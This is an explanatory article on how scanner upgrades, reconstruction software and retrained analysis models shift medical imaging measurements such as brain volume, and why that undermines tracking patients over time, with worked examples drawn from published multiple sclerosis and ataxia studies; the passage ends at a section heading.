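# Model and scanner updates that break the comparability of measurements over time

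## Why readings from different versions may not be comparable

Doctors, researchers and public agencies track changes in things such as the volume of a patient's brain, the density of a damaged lung or the extent of a forest by subtracting an earlier reading from a later one. This works only if the instrument stayed the same in between. The instrument includes the scanner or sensor and all the software that turns its raw signal into a reported number. Much of that software now contains trained models, which their makers revise, and a revision can change the reported number even when the thing measured has not changed.

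A version shift is a difference in readings caused by a change in the instrument. Two readings are comparable if the difference between them can be taken as real change. A review of eye measurements repeated over time, *Dynamic Oculomics for Diagnostic Monitoring* (Avitabile, Toro and colleagues, 2026), lists common causes of version shift. Retraining a model, changing the preprocessing, updating software or switching devices can each alter the score of a patient who has not changed.

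### The measurement chain

A woman with multiple sclerosis, a disease in which the immune system attacks the brain and spinal cord, might have two magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scans a year apart. Her neurologist tracks her brain volume because shrinkage is a marker of nerve damage and is associated with disability, according to *Real-world brain volumetry in multiple sclerosis* (2025). According to the same study, few clinics rely on this measurement in routine care because using different scanners introduces error. The woman's first report gives a volume of 1,200 millilitres and her second gives 1,181, a loss of about 1.6%.

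Both figures came from a measurement chain, which is everything between her brain and the reported number. The first link is the scanner, which picks up radio signals from the tissue. A magnet of a different strength changes the contrast between grey and white matter. Reconstruction software then computes an image from the signals. A new release may sharpen edges or suppress noise, and either change can move the brain's apparent boundary. If the brain were a smooth ball of 1,200 millilitres, moving its surface inward by a tenth of a millimetre would reduce its volume by about 5 millilitres, or 0.45%. The reduction would be larger for a real brain, because its folds give it far more surface than a ball.

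The next step is preprocessing, which Šišić, Barakovic and colleagues (2026) describe in detail in *Agreement and longitudinal repeatability of established brain volumetry pipelines across healthy controls*. One program removes the skull from the image. In multiple sclerosis, another fills the lesions with the brightness of the surrounding white matter, because lesions otherwise disrupt the tissue classification that follows. In some of their scans of people with Alzheimer's disease, the skull-removal tool worked poorly and the volumes came out too high or too low, so the team switched to another tool for the whole Alzheimer's group.

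A model then assigns each small cube of the image to grey matter, white matter or something else. A trained model does this using weights, which are numbers fitted to example scans, and retraining replaces them. The grey-matter total that Šišić and colleagues took from FreeSurfer, a widely used program, includes the cerebellum and leaves out the brainstem, but other programs use the same name for a total with different boundaries. Many analyses also divide the result by the volume inside the skull to allow for head size, so a new estimate of that volume changes the result even for an identical brain.

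The last steps in the chain are the cut-off, which turns the number into a finding such as "abnormal loss", and the report, which may add a percentile against healthy people of the same age. The maker can replace the reference database behind that percentile. Cut-offs also tie a field to one release of a program. For example, doctors stage Huntington's disease partly by volume thresholds derived with FreeSurfer. Šišić and colleagues say that moving to a newer release in this case may mean reprocessing every old scan or running a formal study to link results from the two releases.

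A version is one fixed state of the whole measurement chain, so a change to any link makes a new version. Guidance from the Quantitative Imaging Biomarkers Alliance (QIBA, 2017) on what makers and clinics may claim for a measurement likewise treats a change to the image-analysis software alone as, in effect, a change of measuring system. For tumour volumes, it also counts the radiologist as a component. A "locked" model is therefore a weaker safeguard than it sounds. *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives* describes the locking rule of China's medical device regulator, the NMPA, which requires an algorithm in use to return the same result for the same input. But if a hospital replaces its scanner, the locked model receives a different input for the same brain, and its result may change.

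### What an observed change contains

Statisticians write a reading as the true value plus a bias plus noise. The bias is the part of the error that stays the same from one reading to the next. The noise is the part that varies, for instance because the patient lies a little differently in the scanner. Ye, Lim and Huang (2022), in *Statistical considerations for repeatability and reproducibility of quantitative imaging biomarkers*, give the bias a time index, which allows it to differ between visits. Subtracting the first reading from the second then gives

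observed change = true change + (new bias − old bias) + noise.

If the version stays the same, the two biases are equal and cancel, so an instrument with a constant error can still measure change. If the version changes, the difference in the bracket is no longer zero and is added to the patient's measured change. Suppose the old version measured this woman's brain 0.3% too high, the new one measures it 0.9% too low, and there was no noise. Of her apparent loss of 1.6%, 1.2 points come from the update and 0.4 from her brain. The error can equally go the other way, so that a real loss of 1.6% appears as 0.4% and nobody reacts.

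We cannot tell from her two numbers which of these happened, because they give one equation with three unknowns. Ye and colleagues point out that nobody can find the bias from the readings alone. Finding it requires an outside reference such as a phantom, an object of known properties that technicians scan in place of a patient. Their model also includes a slope, for instruments whose error grows with the quantity measured. If an update changes the slope from 1.00 to 0.98, a brain of 1,200 millilitres seems to lose 24 millilitres and one of 1,000 seems to lose 20, so a fixed correction in millilitres that is right for one patient is wrong for another.

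Noise is usually measured by the within-subject standard deviation, s, which is the typical scatter of repeated readings of one person whose true value has not changed. The lecture on measurement error in the University of York's *Measurement in Health and Disease* calculates s for two students who each blew twenty times into a device that measures how fast they can breathe out. Their readings had standard deviations of 14.3 and 5.7 litres per minute. Averaging the squares of these and taking the square root gives s = 10.9 litres per minute. The calculation is simpler with only two readings per person. According to *Statistics Notes*, a series in the *BMJ*, one squares the difference between each person's readings, adds up the squares, divides by twice the number of people, and takes the square root.

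From s follows the smallest detectable change, the smallest difference between two readings of one subject that noise is unlikely to produce:

smallest detectable change = 1.96 × √2 × s ≈ 2.77 × s.

The formula includes √2 because both readings carry noise and their variances add. It includes 1.96 because the middle 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean. With an s of 0.5%, a plausible figure used for illustration, the smallest detectable change in brain volume is about 1.4%. QIBA calls this quantity the repeatability coefficient and, for lung density in emphysema, calculates a limit of 18 units from an s of 6.5. Clinical psychologists apply the same reasoning to questionnaire scores. Their Reliable Change Index divides a change by the standard error of the difference and counts anything beyond 1.96 as reliable. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) applies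 the index to language models.

The woman's 1.6% exceeds the 1.4% limit, so her neurologist would conclude that her brain has shrunk. The rule does not support that conclusion after an update, because it assumes that the mean difference between two readings of an unchanged person is "of course zero", as the University of York lecture puts it. A shift between versions makes that mean difference nonzero. With s at 0.5%, a stable patient measured twice on one version exceeds the limit in 5% of pairs. That rises to about 29% if the second reading comes from a new version that reads 1% lower, and to about 81% if the new version reads 2% lower.

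Taking more measurements does not remove the shift, and it can make false findings of change more likely. Averaging four scans at each visit halves s and lowers the limit to 0.7%, but the shift stays at 1%, so the stable patient's measured change now exceeds the limit about 81% of the time. In a trial with a thousand patients, averaging removes nearly all the noise but none of the shift, because the shift moves every patient's reading in the same direction.

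One could widen the limit instead. QIBA defines a reproducibility coefficient for readings taken under different conditions, which adds the variance between conditions to the variance within a person. If versions scatter around one another with a standard deviation of 0.8%, the limit for brain volume rises from 1.4% to 2.6%. The wider limit prevents many false alarms, but real losses of 2% go unnoticed. It also treats the shift as random, although for a clinic that has installed a particular update, the shift is fixed. Estimating that shift and removing it makes better use of the data than widening the limit.

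### Accuracy and comparability

Makers and regulators usually judge a new version by its accuracy, or how close its readings come to the true value, but two equally accurate versions can still give readings that are not comparable. Suppose the old version reads 1% high and the new one 1% low. For a true brain volume of 1,200 millilitres, the readings are 1,212 and 1,188. Each is off by 12 millilitres, so the two versions are equally accurate. Yet a patient whose brain is perfectly stable appears to lose about 2% of its volume on the day of the update, well past the smallest detectable change. If both versions instead read 5% high, they would be much less accurate, but a trend measured across them would be sound.

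The same thing happens with yes-or-no results. Suppose two versions each misclassify 10 of the same 100 patients, with no overlap between the two groups of 10. Accuracy is 90% for both versions, but 20 patients receive a different label without any change in their health. Similarly, Cacioli notes that a language model's average score can rise slightly when many answers improve and nearly as many get worse.

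Rules that look only at performance can allow an update that shifts readings. According to the article on the NMPA, the Chinese regulator treats an update based on new training data as minor, with no new submission, unless performance differs significantly from that of the registered version. Two versions that err by 1% in opposite directions could perform equally well, so the update could pass. Fixed tolerances have a similar gap. QIBA counts an average bias below 5% as negligible, so a scanner that reads 4% high and one that reads 4% low both qualify, although their readings differ by 8 percentage points. That difference matters little for small lung tumours, where QIBA puts the smallest detectable change in volume at 39%, but it would invalidate a comparison of brain scans meant to detect a 1.4% loss of volume.

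A high correlation between old and new readings does not show that they are comparable either. Avitabile and colleagues point out that correlation can stay high while one system always reads above the other. If the new version adds exactly 2% to every reading, the correlation is perfect, but every trend measured across the update is wrong.

### Offset changes, order changes and loss of resolution

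So far the shift has been a single number that applies to everyone. Often it is not, and then the repair is different too. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, set out the possibilities with one formula. They devised it for language models that grade research proposals, but it fits any score that combines several features of a case:

score = g(w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b).

The z's are the features of the case, the w's are the version's weights for those features, b is an offset, and g is an increasing function that turns the sum into the reported score. An update can change b, the w's or g.

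For example, three patients might each have a severity score based on two features, brain shrinkage and lesions. The old version adds the points for each feature. None of the patients changes between the old reading and the new one.

| Patient | Shrinkage | Lesions | Old score | New score, offset change | New score, order change | New score, loss of resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 6 | 16 | 19 | 18 | 15 |
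| B | 3 | 13 | 16 | 19 | 11 | 15 |
| C | 8 | 2 | 10 | 13 | 13 | 15 |
| Average | | | 14 | 17 | 14 | 15 |

In an offset change, only b changes, here by 3 points. All patients keep their order, and subtracting 3 from the new scores restores the old scale. If g is curved, the size of the correction depends on the score. In a risk score that reports probabilities, for example, the same change in b can raise one patient from 50% to 62% and another from 2% to only 3.3%. The patients still keep their order, so a formula that accounts for the curve can restore the old scale.

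In an order change, the weights change relative to one another. The new version in the table multiplies shrinkage by 1.5 and lesions by 0.5, so Patient C, who used to score well below B, now scores above B. Patients A and B both scored 16 on the old version but score 18 and 11 on the new one. No formula can calculate the new scores from the old scores alone, because it would have to turn 16 into two different numbers. The average is still 14, so a clinic that checks only its average would find nothing wrong, even though B's score dropped by 5 points while B's disease was stable.

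Zhang and Yang prove when a formula can convert old scores into new ones. If every new weight is the old weight times the same positive constant, the formula undoes the old g, removes the old offset, multiplies by the constant, adds the new offset and applies the new g. If the update had doubled both weights, for example, halving the new scores would have made them comparable with the old ones. A negative constant would reverse the ranking, but a falling formula could still convert the scores. If no single constant turns the old weights into the new ones, and the cases are varied enough, the two versions will rank some pairs alike and others in opposite ways, so no rising or falling formula can convert the scores. In the table, the new score equals the old score plus half the difference between shrinkage and lesions, which is +2 for A, −5 for B and +3 for C. These amounts can't be worked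 out from the old total alone, so to repair the record, someone has to run the new version on the stored scans, or go back to the separate features if the clinic kept them.

Patients with similar scores sometimes swap ranks even when the same version measures them twice. Swaps between versions suggest a change in ranking only if they are more frequent than swaps between repeat measurements with one version.

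A version loses resolution when g becomes almost flat over the range in which the patients fall, so that they all get nearly the same score. In the table, the new version computes, say, 15.1 for A and B and 14.9 for C, and reports 15 for all three. Every old score then converts to 15, which is of no use, and nobody can convert 15 back to 16 or 10. The loss can be partial, so that a version still separates mild from severe disease but not severe from very severe. It can also escape notice, because the earlier links may still work, so that a model describes each case correctly but gives them all the same score. Zhang and Yang advise recalibrating after an offset change, rescoring the cases after an order change, and withholding a version that has lost its resolution.

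They acknowledge that their formula is an idealisation. It assumes that both versions use the same features and differ only in how they combine them. A new scanner or a retrained image model can alter the features themselves, which makes a formula based on the old score even less likely to predict the new one. Real updates also combine different kinds of change, such as a general offset and some reordering.

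### Shifts that differ between groups of patients

A version may shift one group's readings more than another's. QIBA warns that bias and noise can depend on the organ, the stage of disease or the shape of a tumour. A performance claim may then give one figure wide enough for everybody, give a separate figure for each group, or exclude some groups. Šišić and colleagues found that the gap in measured grey matter between the highest-reading and lowest-reading brain-volume programs was 6.6% of the volume inside the skull in healthy people and 7.6% in people with Alzheimer's disease. Ye and colleagues model this kind of difference with an interaction term, which represents the part of the shift that varies from subject to subject, separately from the part that all subjects share.

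A single correction may not make readings from two versions comparable if the update affects some groups more than others. Suppose that a new version lowers readings by 0.5% in healthy people and by 1.5% in patients with Alzheimer's disease. A hospital scans healthy volunteers with both versions, finds a 0.5% shift, and corrects everybody's readings by that amount. The volunteers' readings are now right, but the patients' still show a false loss of 1%. Estimating the shift from a mixed sample does not solve the problem. With 80 healthy people and 20 patients, the average shift is 0.7%, and correcting by that amount leaves the healthy people with a false gain of 0.2% and the patients with a false loss of 0.8%. In a study that compares the two groups over time, this 1-point difference would look like faster disease progression.

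If staff know which group each person belongs to, and the shift is steady within each group, two separate corrections are enough. Often they do not know, for example when the measurement is meant to find out whether a person has the disease. The right correction then depends on the diagnosis that staff are trying to make.

### Silent updates and population drift

An update is silent if the person reading the trend is not told about it when they read it. The maker may have published release notes and the hospital's technicians may have installed the new version carefully, but the update is still silent for a neurologist who sees only two points joined by a line. The name of a measurement can stay the same when the method changes. Avitabile and colleagues write that, in scans that map the small blood vessels of the eye, makers can change the removal of artefacts, the thresholds or the treatment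 of large vessels without renaming the reported variable. A repair can also be a silent update. When a maker recalibrates a model because its risk estimates have become too high, the model improves, but the patient's earlier scores are no longer comparable with the later ones unless someone works out how the two sets of scores relate.

*Predetermined Change Control Plans*, an article on American rules for planned updates, sets out the principle that users should know how a device performs before and after a change. This information helps them judge the device, but it isn't enough to compare readings from different versions. A neurologist who is told that sensitivity rose from 91% to 92% still doesn't know how far the reading of an unchanged brain has moved, and she needs that figure to interpret a patient's readings over time. At the least, she needs a version number beside each reading.

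People who monitor medical AI worry more often about population drift, a change in the people measured, than about version changes. *Artificial Intelligence for Patient-Reported Outcomes in Oncology* similarly defines algorithmic drift as a decline in performance when patient populations or clinical practice change. Population drift and version changes can look the same on a chart of clinic averages. A memory clinic's average brain volume falls if it begins to receive older patients or installs a version that gives lower readings. But the arrival of older patients does not affect the difference between one patient's two readings, whereas a version change between those readings does.

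Rerunning a stored scan through the current software helps to distinguish a change in the population from the effect of an update. The result will match the original if only the population has changed and the software is deterministic, but will differ if an update has shifted the reading. This check cannot detect a shift in the scanner itself, because the stored image came from the old scanner. That requires measuring a phantom or a person on both machines. The population and the equipment can also change together, for example when a hospital opens a new wing with new scanners and starts to take referrals from another district. The average then moves for both reasons, and nobody can say how much each contributed without cases measured on both versions.

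## Scanner replacements and upgrades

A person with multiple sclerosis may have brain scans for decades, and few scanners stay unchanged for that long. Hospitals replace scanners, and manufacturers upgrade the coils, electronics and software of those already in use. In *MAGNIMS consensus recommendations on the use of brain and spinal cord atrophy*, Sastre-Garriga, Pareto and colleagues (2020) call such upgrades unavoidable, particularly in long studies. MAGNIMS is a European network of research groups that study the disease with MRI.

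### How a scanner moves the edge of the brain

A volume measurement depends on where the software draws the edge between tissues. An MRI scan consists of small cubes called voxels, often 1 mm on each side. A voxel at the surface of the brain contains both tissue and surrounding fluid, so its brightness lies between the two, and the software has to classify it as brain or not.

Suppose grey matter has a brightness of 60, fluid has a brightness of 20, and a program counts every voxel above 40 as brain. A voxel at the brain's surface counts if more than half of it is grey matter. If a new scanner shows grey matter at 70 and fluid still at 20, the voxel counts if more than 40% of it is grey matter. On average, the apparent surface moves outward by a tenth of a voxel, or 0.1 mm for 1 mm voxels, which adds at least 0.45% to the brain's measured volume. Real programs estimate the brightness of each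 tissue separately for each scan, which removes much of this error, but they are less accurate where contrast is weak or brightness varies across the image.

Field strength, measured in tesla (T), changes the contrast because tissues recover from the scanner's radio pulses at different speeds, which depend on the field. For this reason, van Nederpelt, Amiri and colleagues (2023), in *Reliability of brain atrophy measurements in multiple sclerosis using MRI*, expect programs to divide the brain differently at 1.5 T and 3 T. Staff can also change the contrast on the same magnet by adjusting the pulse timing.

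The receiving coil is the set of antennas around the patient's head. A coil with more antennas, or with antennas in different places, picks up a stronger signal from some parts of the brain. Edges there that noise used to hide become visible, while other parts of the image may hardly change.

Gradient coils vary the magnetic field across the head so the scanner can locate each signal. The variation is not perfectly even, so the image comes out slightly stretched or squeezed. A stretch of 0.5% in all three directions adds 1.5% to a volume. Even a small shift of the head along the length of the scanner notably affects the measured change in brain volume, according to Sastre-Garriga and colleagues. They prefer the manufacturers' software correction to the slow work of positioning each patient identically at every scan.

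If a new release of the reconstruction software removes more noise or sharpens edges, fewer voxels have an in-between brightness, and the measured boundary may move.

### A change from 1.5 to 3 tesla

In 2016 the University Hospital Basel replaced a 1.5 T Siemens scanner with a 3 T model from the same maker. *Brain atrophy measurement over a MRI scanner change in multiple sclerosis* (Sinnecker, Schädelin and colleagues, 2022) describes 20 patients and 26 healthy people who were scanned on the old machine and again on the new one, a median of three and a half months later. The researchers measured the change with SIENA, a program that aligns two scans of one person and calculates how far the edge of the brain has moved. SIENA uses the skull to correct for geometric differences between the images, but it cannot correct for a difference in contrast.

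The healthy people appeared to lose 3.4% of their brain volume (standard deviation 0.6%), and the patients 4.1% (standard deviation 0.8%). Healthy adults lose about 0.05% a year in their twenties and 0.3% a year in their sixties, so nearly all of the healthy group's apparent loss came from the change of scanner. Some researchers have proposed 0.4% a year as the cut-off for abnormal loss in multiple sclerosis, and practically every healthy volunteer would have crossed it within a few months.

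Van Nederpelt and colleagues put the yearly loss in multiple sclerosis at roughly 0.5 to 1.35%. At those rates, a patient would take between 2.5 and 7 years to lose 3.4%.

The Basel team first tried to repair the images by evening out the brightness within each scan, matching the range of brightness between scans, and filling in the lesions, but none of this improved the measurements. They then added 3.4 percentage points to each patient's measured change. After this correction, the patients' average change was −0.7%. The scanner's estimated effect in a statistical model shrank from −3.6% to −0.2% and was no longer significant.

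The corrected average loss is still larger than the disease should cause. At 0.5 to 1.35% a year, patients should lose only 0.15 to 0.4% in three and a half months. Chance could explain the excess, since the 95% confidence interval for the gap between patients and healthy people ran from 0.28 to 1.20 points. But the new scanner may also have shifted the patients' readings more than the healthy group's. The patients averaged 55 years old and had lesions, while the healthy people averaged 31. Sinnecker and colleagues found no significant influence of age or sex on the shift, but with only 26 mostly young people, they could easily have missed one. If the shift grows with age or disease, the corrected measurements still include some false loss in every patient.

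The corrective term is itself uncertain by about 0.27 points in either direction. Only more healthy volunteers would reduce this error.

The correction is much less useful for an individual patient. Adding the same number to every reading does not change the spread, and the standard deviation of 0.8% is about as large as a year's atrophy. If the corrected changes follow a normal distribution, 95% of patients fall between a loss of 2.3% and a gain of 0.9%. Some of this spread is ordinary noise that would exist without a new scanner, and some is biological. In one experiment that Sastre-Garriga and colleagues cite, going without water overnight lowered brain volume by up to 0.55%, and drinking again raised it by up to 0.72%. The scanner change may also have affected some people more than others, but one scan on each machine is not enough to separate these causes. The Basel team say their correction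 is for groups, not single patients, and holds only for their own change of scanner, so every other hospital would have to work out its own.

They also checked how brain volume loss related to disability, scored on a standard scale from 0 to 10. When they left out the changes measured across the two scanners, each 1% of lost volume was associated with a disability score 0.14 points higher. Including those changes uncorrected reduced the figure to 0.03, and correcting them raised it to 0.09. None of the three associations was statistically significant, but a false loss of 3.4% in one interval would weaken a real association in this way.

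The hospital had removed the old scanner, so the team could not scan the healthy people on both machines in the same week. They had to assume that these people's brains stayed the same for three and a half months, which is a weakness of the study.

### Why reliable scanners can still disagree

Readings can shift even when field strength stays the same. Medawar, Thieleking and colleagues (2021) compared two successive 3 T Siemens scanners, the Verio and the Skyra, in *Estimating the effect of a scanner upgrade on measures of grey matter*. They scanned 116 healthy adults on the Verio and about eight weeks later on the Skyra, and measured grey matter with FreeSurfer.

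Reliability between scanners was above 0.8 in every region, which the researchers rated as excellent. Yet measurements of the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, differed significantly between scanners in 67% of regions for thickness, 91% for volume and 92% for surface area. The differences were typically around 2 to 4%.

These results are compatible because of how researchers calculate reliability. The team used the intraclass correlation:

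intraclass correlation = variance between people ÷ (variance between people + variance due to the scanner shift + variance due to noise).

Brains differ so much in size that the variance between people is usually much larger than the other two terms. Suppose the volume of some structure varies between people with a standard deviation of 10%, noise has a standard deviation of 1%, and the new scanner reads 2% higher. In squared percentage points, the variance between people is 100, the shift contributes 2 and the noise contributes 1. The intraclass correlation is 100/103, or 0.97. A shift of 5% would still give 0.88. The correlation would not fall below 0.75, where the team's "excellent" band begins, until the shift reached about 8%.

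The significance test instead uses each person's difference between the two scanners, which removes the variation between people. With 116 people and the same noise, it would detect a shift of only 0.3%. A high intraclass correlation therefore shows that two scanners distinguish large brains from small ones about equally well, but a doctor who follows one patient from the old scanner to the new one needs to know the shift.

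Some of the percentages include noise. The two readings of the left amygdala differed by 3.2% on average, but neither scanner read consistently higher, so there was no significant shift. Readings of the left hippocampus differed by 2.2%, and the Skyra's were consistently higher. Healthy older people lose about 1% of the hippocampus a year, so a move from the Verio to the Skyra could conceal up to two years of loss.

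The cortex measured thicker on the Skyra in the middle of the frontal lobes and thinner towards the back and sides. These differences nearly cancelled out across all regions, averaging 0.2%, so the average thickness would have hidden them.

Medawar and colleagues tested whether gradient distortion caused the differences between the scanners. Correcting both sets of images for distortion reduced the differences in thickness only slightly, and 62.5% of regions still differed significantly. It did not reduce the differences in deep structures. Contrast between grey and white matter was higher on the older scanner, but this did not explain the pattern of differences either. The team suspect a combination of slight differences in scale and brightness. The default images from the two scanners differed most, because only the Skyra corrected for distortion by default, while the Verio did not.

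The study acknowledges that it probably overstates the effect of an upgrade. It compared two separate machines, each with its own magnet, whereas an upgrade from Verio to Skyra keeps the magnet and replaces the parts around it.

### A new head coil in Friedreich ataxia

In *Brain MRI detects early-stage alterations and disease progression in Friedreich ataxia*, Adanyeguh, Joers and colleagues (2023) followed patients at the University of Minnesota for up to three years. Friedreich ataxia is an inherited disease that damages the spinal cord and cerebellum. During the study, the university upgraded its scanner from a Siemens Trio to a Prisma.

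The cerebellum shrank by 0.7% a year on average when both scans in a pair came from the same scanner, but appeared to grow by 1.3% a year when one scan was taken before the upgrade and the other after. The difference was statistically significant (P = 2 × 10⁻⁹). The team attribute this difference to the new coil, which covers the neck as well as the head and has 64 channels instead of 32. The new coil picks up a stronger signal from the lower part of the brain, where the cerebellum lies.

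Here the error was easy to spot, because a degenerative disease does not make the cerebellum grow. If the coil had shifted the readings by the same amount in the other direction, the cerebellum would have appeared to shrink by 2.7% a year, and readers might have mistaken this for fast progression.

The team had also scanned five healthy volunteers before and after the upgrade, and most measurements looked stable. They note that five people were too few to reveal very small differences. The Basel team had calculated that they needed 20 healthy people to detect a 0.24% change in brain volume.

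Adanyeguh and colleagues dealt with the shift by not comparing a patient's scans across scanners. For each patient, they kept only the scans from the scanner that had produced more of them. If a patient had two scans from each scanner, they calculated the rate of change separately for each scanner and averaged the two rates. This requires no estimate of the shift, but it discards data. For a patient with one scan on the Trio and three on the Prisma, it drops the baseline scan and the first year of follow-up.

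### Upgrades that change only the software

A manufacturer can shift a scanner's measurements without changing its hardware. Hyperfine's portable Swoop scanner has a field of 0.064 T, about a fiftieth that of a 3 T hospital scanner. Staff can take it to patients who cannot easily travel, which makes it attractive for long-term follow-up. Its weak signal needs heavy processing, and trained models do much of it.

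Stockbridge, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility of Volumetric Analysis using Ultra-Low-Field Portable Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, examined an upgrade of the scanner's software from release 8.8.1 to 9.0.0. The new release revised the models that reconstruct the image and remove noise, added a model that increases the resolution afterwards, and changed the scan sequences. Further details of the models are proprietary, so a hospital cannot tell from the documentation how its measurements will change.

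The team scanned ten volunteers twice on the old release and ten others twice on the new one. Repeatability was better on the new release. On one common type of image, the intraclass correlation rose from 0.73 to 0.997 for the cerebellum and from 0.89 to 0.997 for white matter. Each figure comes from pairs of scans on a single release, so it doesn't show whether measurements from the two releases are comparable.

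For that comparison, Stockbridge and colleagues scanned one volunteer in two sessions before the upgrade and two after it. The median change across brain regions was an increase of about 10%, while repeat scans on the same release typically differed by 3 to 4%. The measured volume inside the skull rose by 5.8%, and that of the left hippocampus by 30%. Dividing by the volume inside the skull, the usual correction for head size, would still leave the hippocampus 23% larger. The measured volume of the left thalamus fell by 21%. Results from one person cannot be used to correct other people's measurements, but an adult's brain does not change in this way, so a patient's earlier Swoop volumes should not serve as a baseline for later ones without further checks.

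The Swoop upgrade changed the sequences and the models together, but Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of reconstruction in *Impact of AIR™ Recon DL on magnetic resonance imaging-based quantitative brain structure*. They scanned 74 healthy adults on a 3 T GE scanner and reconstructed the same raw data twice, once conventionally and once with GE's deep-learning software, which removes noise while preserving edges. Any difference in volume between the two reconstructions therefore had to come from the processing.

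Two doctors rated the deep-learning images as better. The hippocampus also measured about 4% larger on both sides (3.93 instead of 3.78 millilitres on the left), and cortical thickness differed significantly in 124 of 148 regions. Hu and colleagues attribute the larger hippocampus to clearer boundaries, and the new volumes may well be more accurate. But if a hospital switches the software on between two visits, a patient who loses 1% of the hippocampus a year could appear to regain four years of loss. The team used the medium setting for noise removal. Another setting could produce a different shift, so a clinic that wants comparable volumes should record both the setting and the software release.

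### Mixed scanners in routine follow-up

Patients also change scanners without an upgrade, because a large hospital has several and uses whichever is available. Van Nederpelt and colleagues measured how this affects the smallest detectable change. In Amsterdam, they scanned 21 people with multiple sclerosis twice on each of three 3 T scanners from different makers, all within eight days, and measured volumes with six free programs. The scanners used different settings, as they do in ordinary care, so the differences between scanners include the effect of the settings.

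| Program | Smallest detectable change in whole-brain volume, same scanner | Smallest detectable change, different scanners |
|---|---|---|
| SAMSEG | 1.0% | 5.7% |
| SynthSeg | 1.3% | 5.5% |
| FastSurfer | 1.4% | 12.2% |
| FreeSurfer | 1.6% | 5.4% |
| CAT12 | 2.6% | 7.6% |
| FSL-SIENAX | 3.7% | 5.8% |

With SAMSEG on a single scanner, a patient who loses 0.5 to 1.35% a year exceeds the limit after nine months to two years. Across scanners, the same patient would take four to eleven years to exceed even the lowest limit in the table. FastSurfer has one of the lower limits on a single scanner but by far the highest across scanners, so a clinic that chose its program by repeatability alone could end up with one that performs poorly when scanners change. Mixing scanners also increases the number of participants a study needs. To detect a 1% difference in brain volume between two groups with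 FastSurfer, a study would need 642 participants instead of 334.

Newer programs can reduce the noise on a single scanner much further. In *Scan-rescan reliability assessment of brain volumetric analysis across scanners and software solutions*, Bürkle, Nazzal and colleagues (2025) scanned twelve people on six scanners, twice within two hours, and compared seven programs. Repeat readings of total brain volume typically varied by 0.09% with the two most repeatable programs, AssemblyNet and AIRAscore. This implies a smallest detectable change of about 0.25%, less than a year's loss in multiple sclerosis. The smallest detectable change would be larger in practice, because scans two hours apart leave out most of the variation in hydration and time of day. The author affiliations include AIRAmed, which makes AIRAscore.

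Scanner and program both affected the volumes significantly, and the program had the stronger effect. Bürkle and colleagues therefore advise keeping the same combination throughout a patient's follow-up. This matters more when noise is low, because low noise reduces the limit for detecting a change but not the shift caused by switching scanner or program.

Practice often falls far short of this advice. *Longitudinal automated brain volumetry versus expert visual assessment of atrophy progression* (Gebest, Weiß and colleagues, 2025) examined a random sample of 20 patients from a psychiatric and memory clinic in Mannheim, Germany. Each patient had two scans, a median of four years apart, and 15 of the 20 had the second scan on a different machine with slightly different settings. A commercial Siemens program measured the brain volumes, and two neuroradiologists judged by eye whether each region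 had shrunk.

In 15 patients, the neuroradiologists saw no change in the right hippocampus, but the program's measurements ranged from a 12% loss to a 28% gain. The hippocampus normally shrinks by less than 1% a year. Differences between scanners may explain some of these errors, but not the 28% gain, which occurred in a patient whose two scans, eleven months apart, came from the same machine. Gebest and colleagues found that the program sometimes removed pieces of brain along with the skull, or counted veins and membranes as brain. Keeping the same scanner removes one source of false change, but someone still has to check the program's outlines.

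### Evidence that the effect can be small

Some upgrades seem to have little effect on measurements. A Boston hospital upgraded the electronics and software of a 3 T scanner during a five-year study by Chu, Kim and colleagues (2018), *Whole brain and deep gray matter atrophy detection over 5 years*. The team scanned three people before and after the upgrade and calculated the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation of the readings divided by their mean). It was below 1% for 8 of 11 measurements. In eleven people scanned twice without an upgrade in between, it was also below 1% for 8 measurements.

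Although the totals match, the set of stable measurements changed. The coefficient of variation rose from 0.49% to 2.37% for brain volume as a share of the volume inside the skull, and from 0.23% to 2.87% for the thalamus as measured by FreeSurfer. With two readings per person, a coefficient of 2.37% corresponds to a difference of about 3.4%, as large as the shift in Basel. In contrast, all the deep structures measured by another program, FSL-FIRST, stayed below 0.8% across the upgrade. Three people are too few to settle either point, but the results suggest that the same upgrade can change one program's measurements and leave another's almost unaffected.

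A large difference in field strength does not always produce a large shift in measured volume. *Comparison of Brain Volume Measurements Made with 0.3- and 3-T MR Imaging* (2022) scanned 40 healthy volunteers at both field strengths and found low average differences for all tissues and most brain regions, with small discrepancies in some areas. In Amsterdam, FSL-SIENAX showed no significant difference in whole-brain volume between the three scanners. This is limited evidence that the scanners agree, because FSL-SIENAX was also the noisiest of the six programs on a single scanner, and noise can hide a shift in a group of 21 people.

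The size of a shift therefore has to be measured for each combination of scanner, settings, program and brain structure. Results from another hospital show what shifts are possible but do not provide a correction.

### What MAGNIMS advises

Sastre-Garriga and colleagues say that reliably measuring change in multiple sclerosis requires follow-up scans from the same magnet with exactly the same sequence. They judge that differences between scanners cause more variation than settings, distortion, movement and ordinary repeat scanning combined. They also ask clinics to account for hydration and the time of day. Brains measure larger in the morning, so a morning scan followed by an afternoon scan on the same, unchanged machine can show an apparent loss comparable to a year's atrophy from the disease. Companies that sell volume measurements should state the size of their error so that doctors can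 disregard smaller changes.

The group also recommend a new baseline scan 6 to 12 months after a patient starts an anti-inflammatory drug. Inflammation swells the brain, and when the drug reduces it, the brain shrinks without losing any more nerve tissue. If a hospital replaces its scanner after a patient starts treatment but before the new baseline scan, all later comparisons can use the new scanner.

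When researchers have to combine scans from different machines, or from before and after an upgrade, MAGNIMS advises them to include the scanner as a variable in the statistical analysis. This works only if the effect of the scanner can be separated from the effect of time. In a two-visit study where everyone is scanned first on the old machine and then on the new one, no analysis of those scans alone can separate ageing from the upgrade. Medawar and colleagues faced this problem when planning the second round of a large population study in Leipzig. They suggest scanning the same people shortly before and after an upgrade to work out a scaling factor, or using statistical harmonisation, which adjusts for differences in average and spread between scanners. The repeat scans have to be planned before the upgrade, because nobody can be scanned on the old configuration afterwards.

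## New versions of software that measures medical images

Researchers can test a change of analysis software more easily than a change of scanner, because they can run the same stored images through both versions. Any difference in the measurements then comes from the software. Researchers have often made this comparison for brain MRI, mostly with FreeSurfer, and a few have done so for commercial products.

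### How software turns an image into a number

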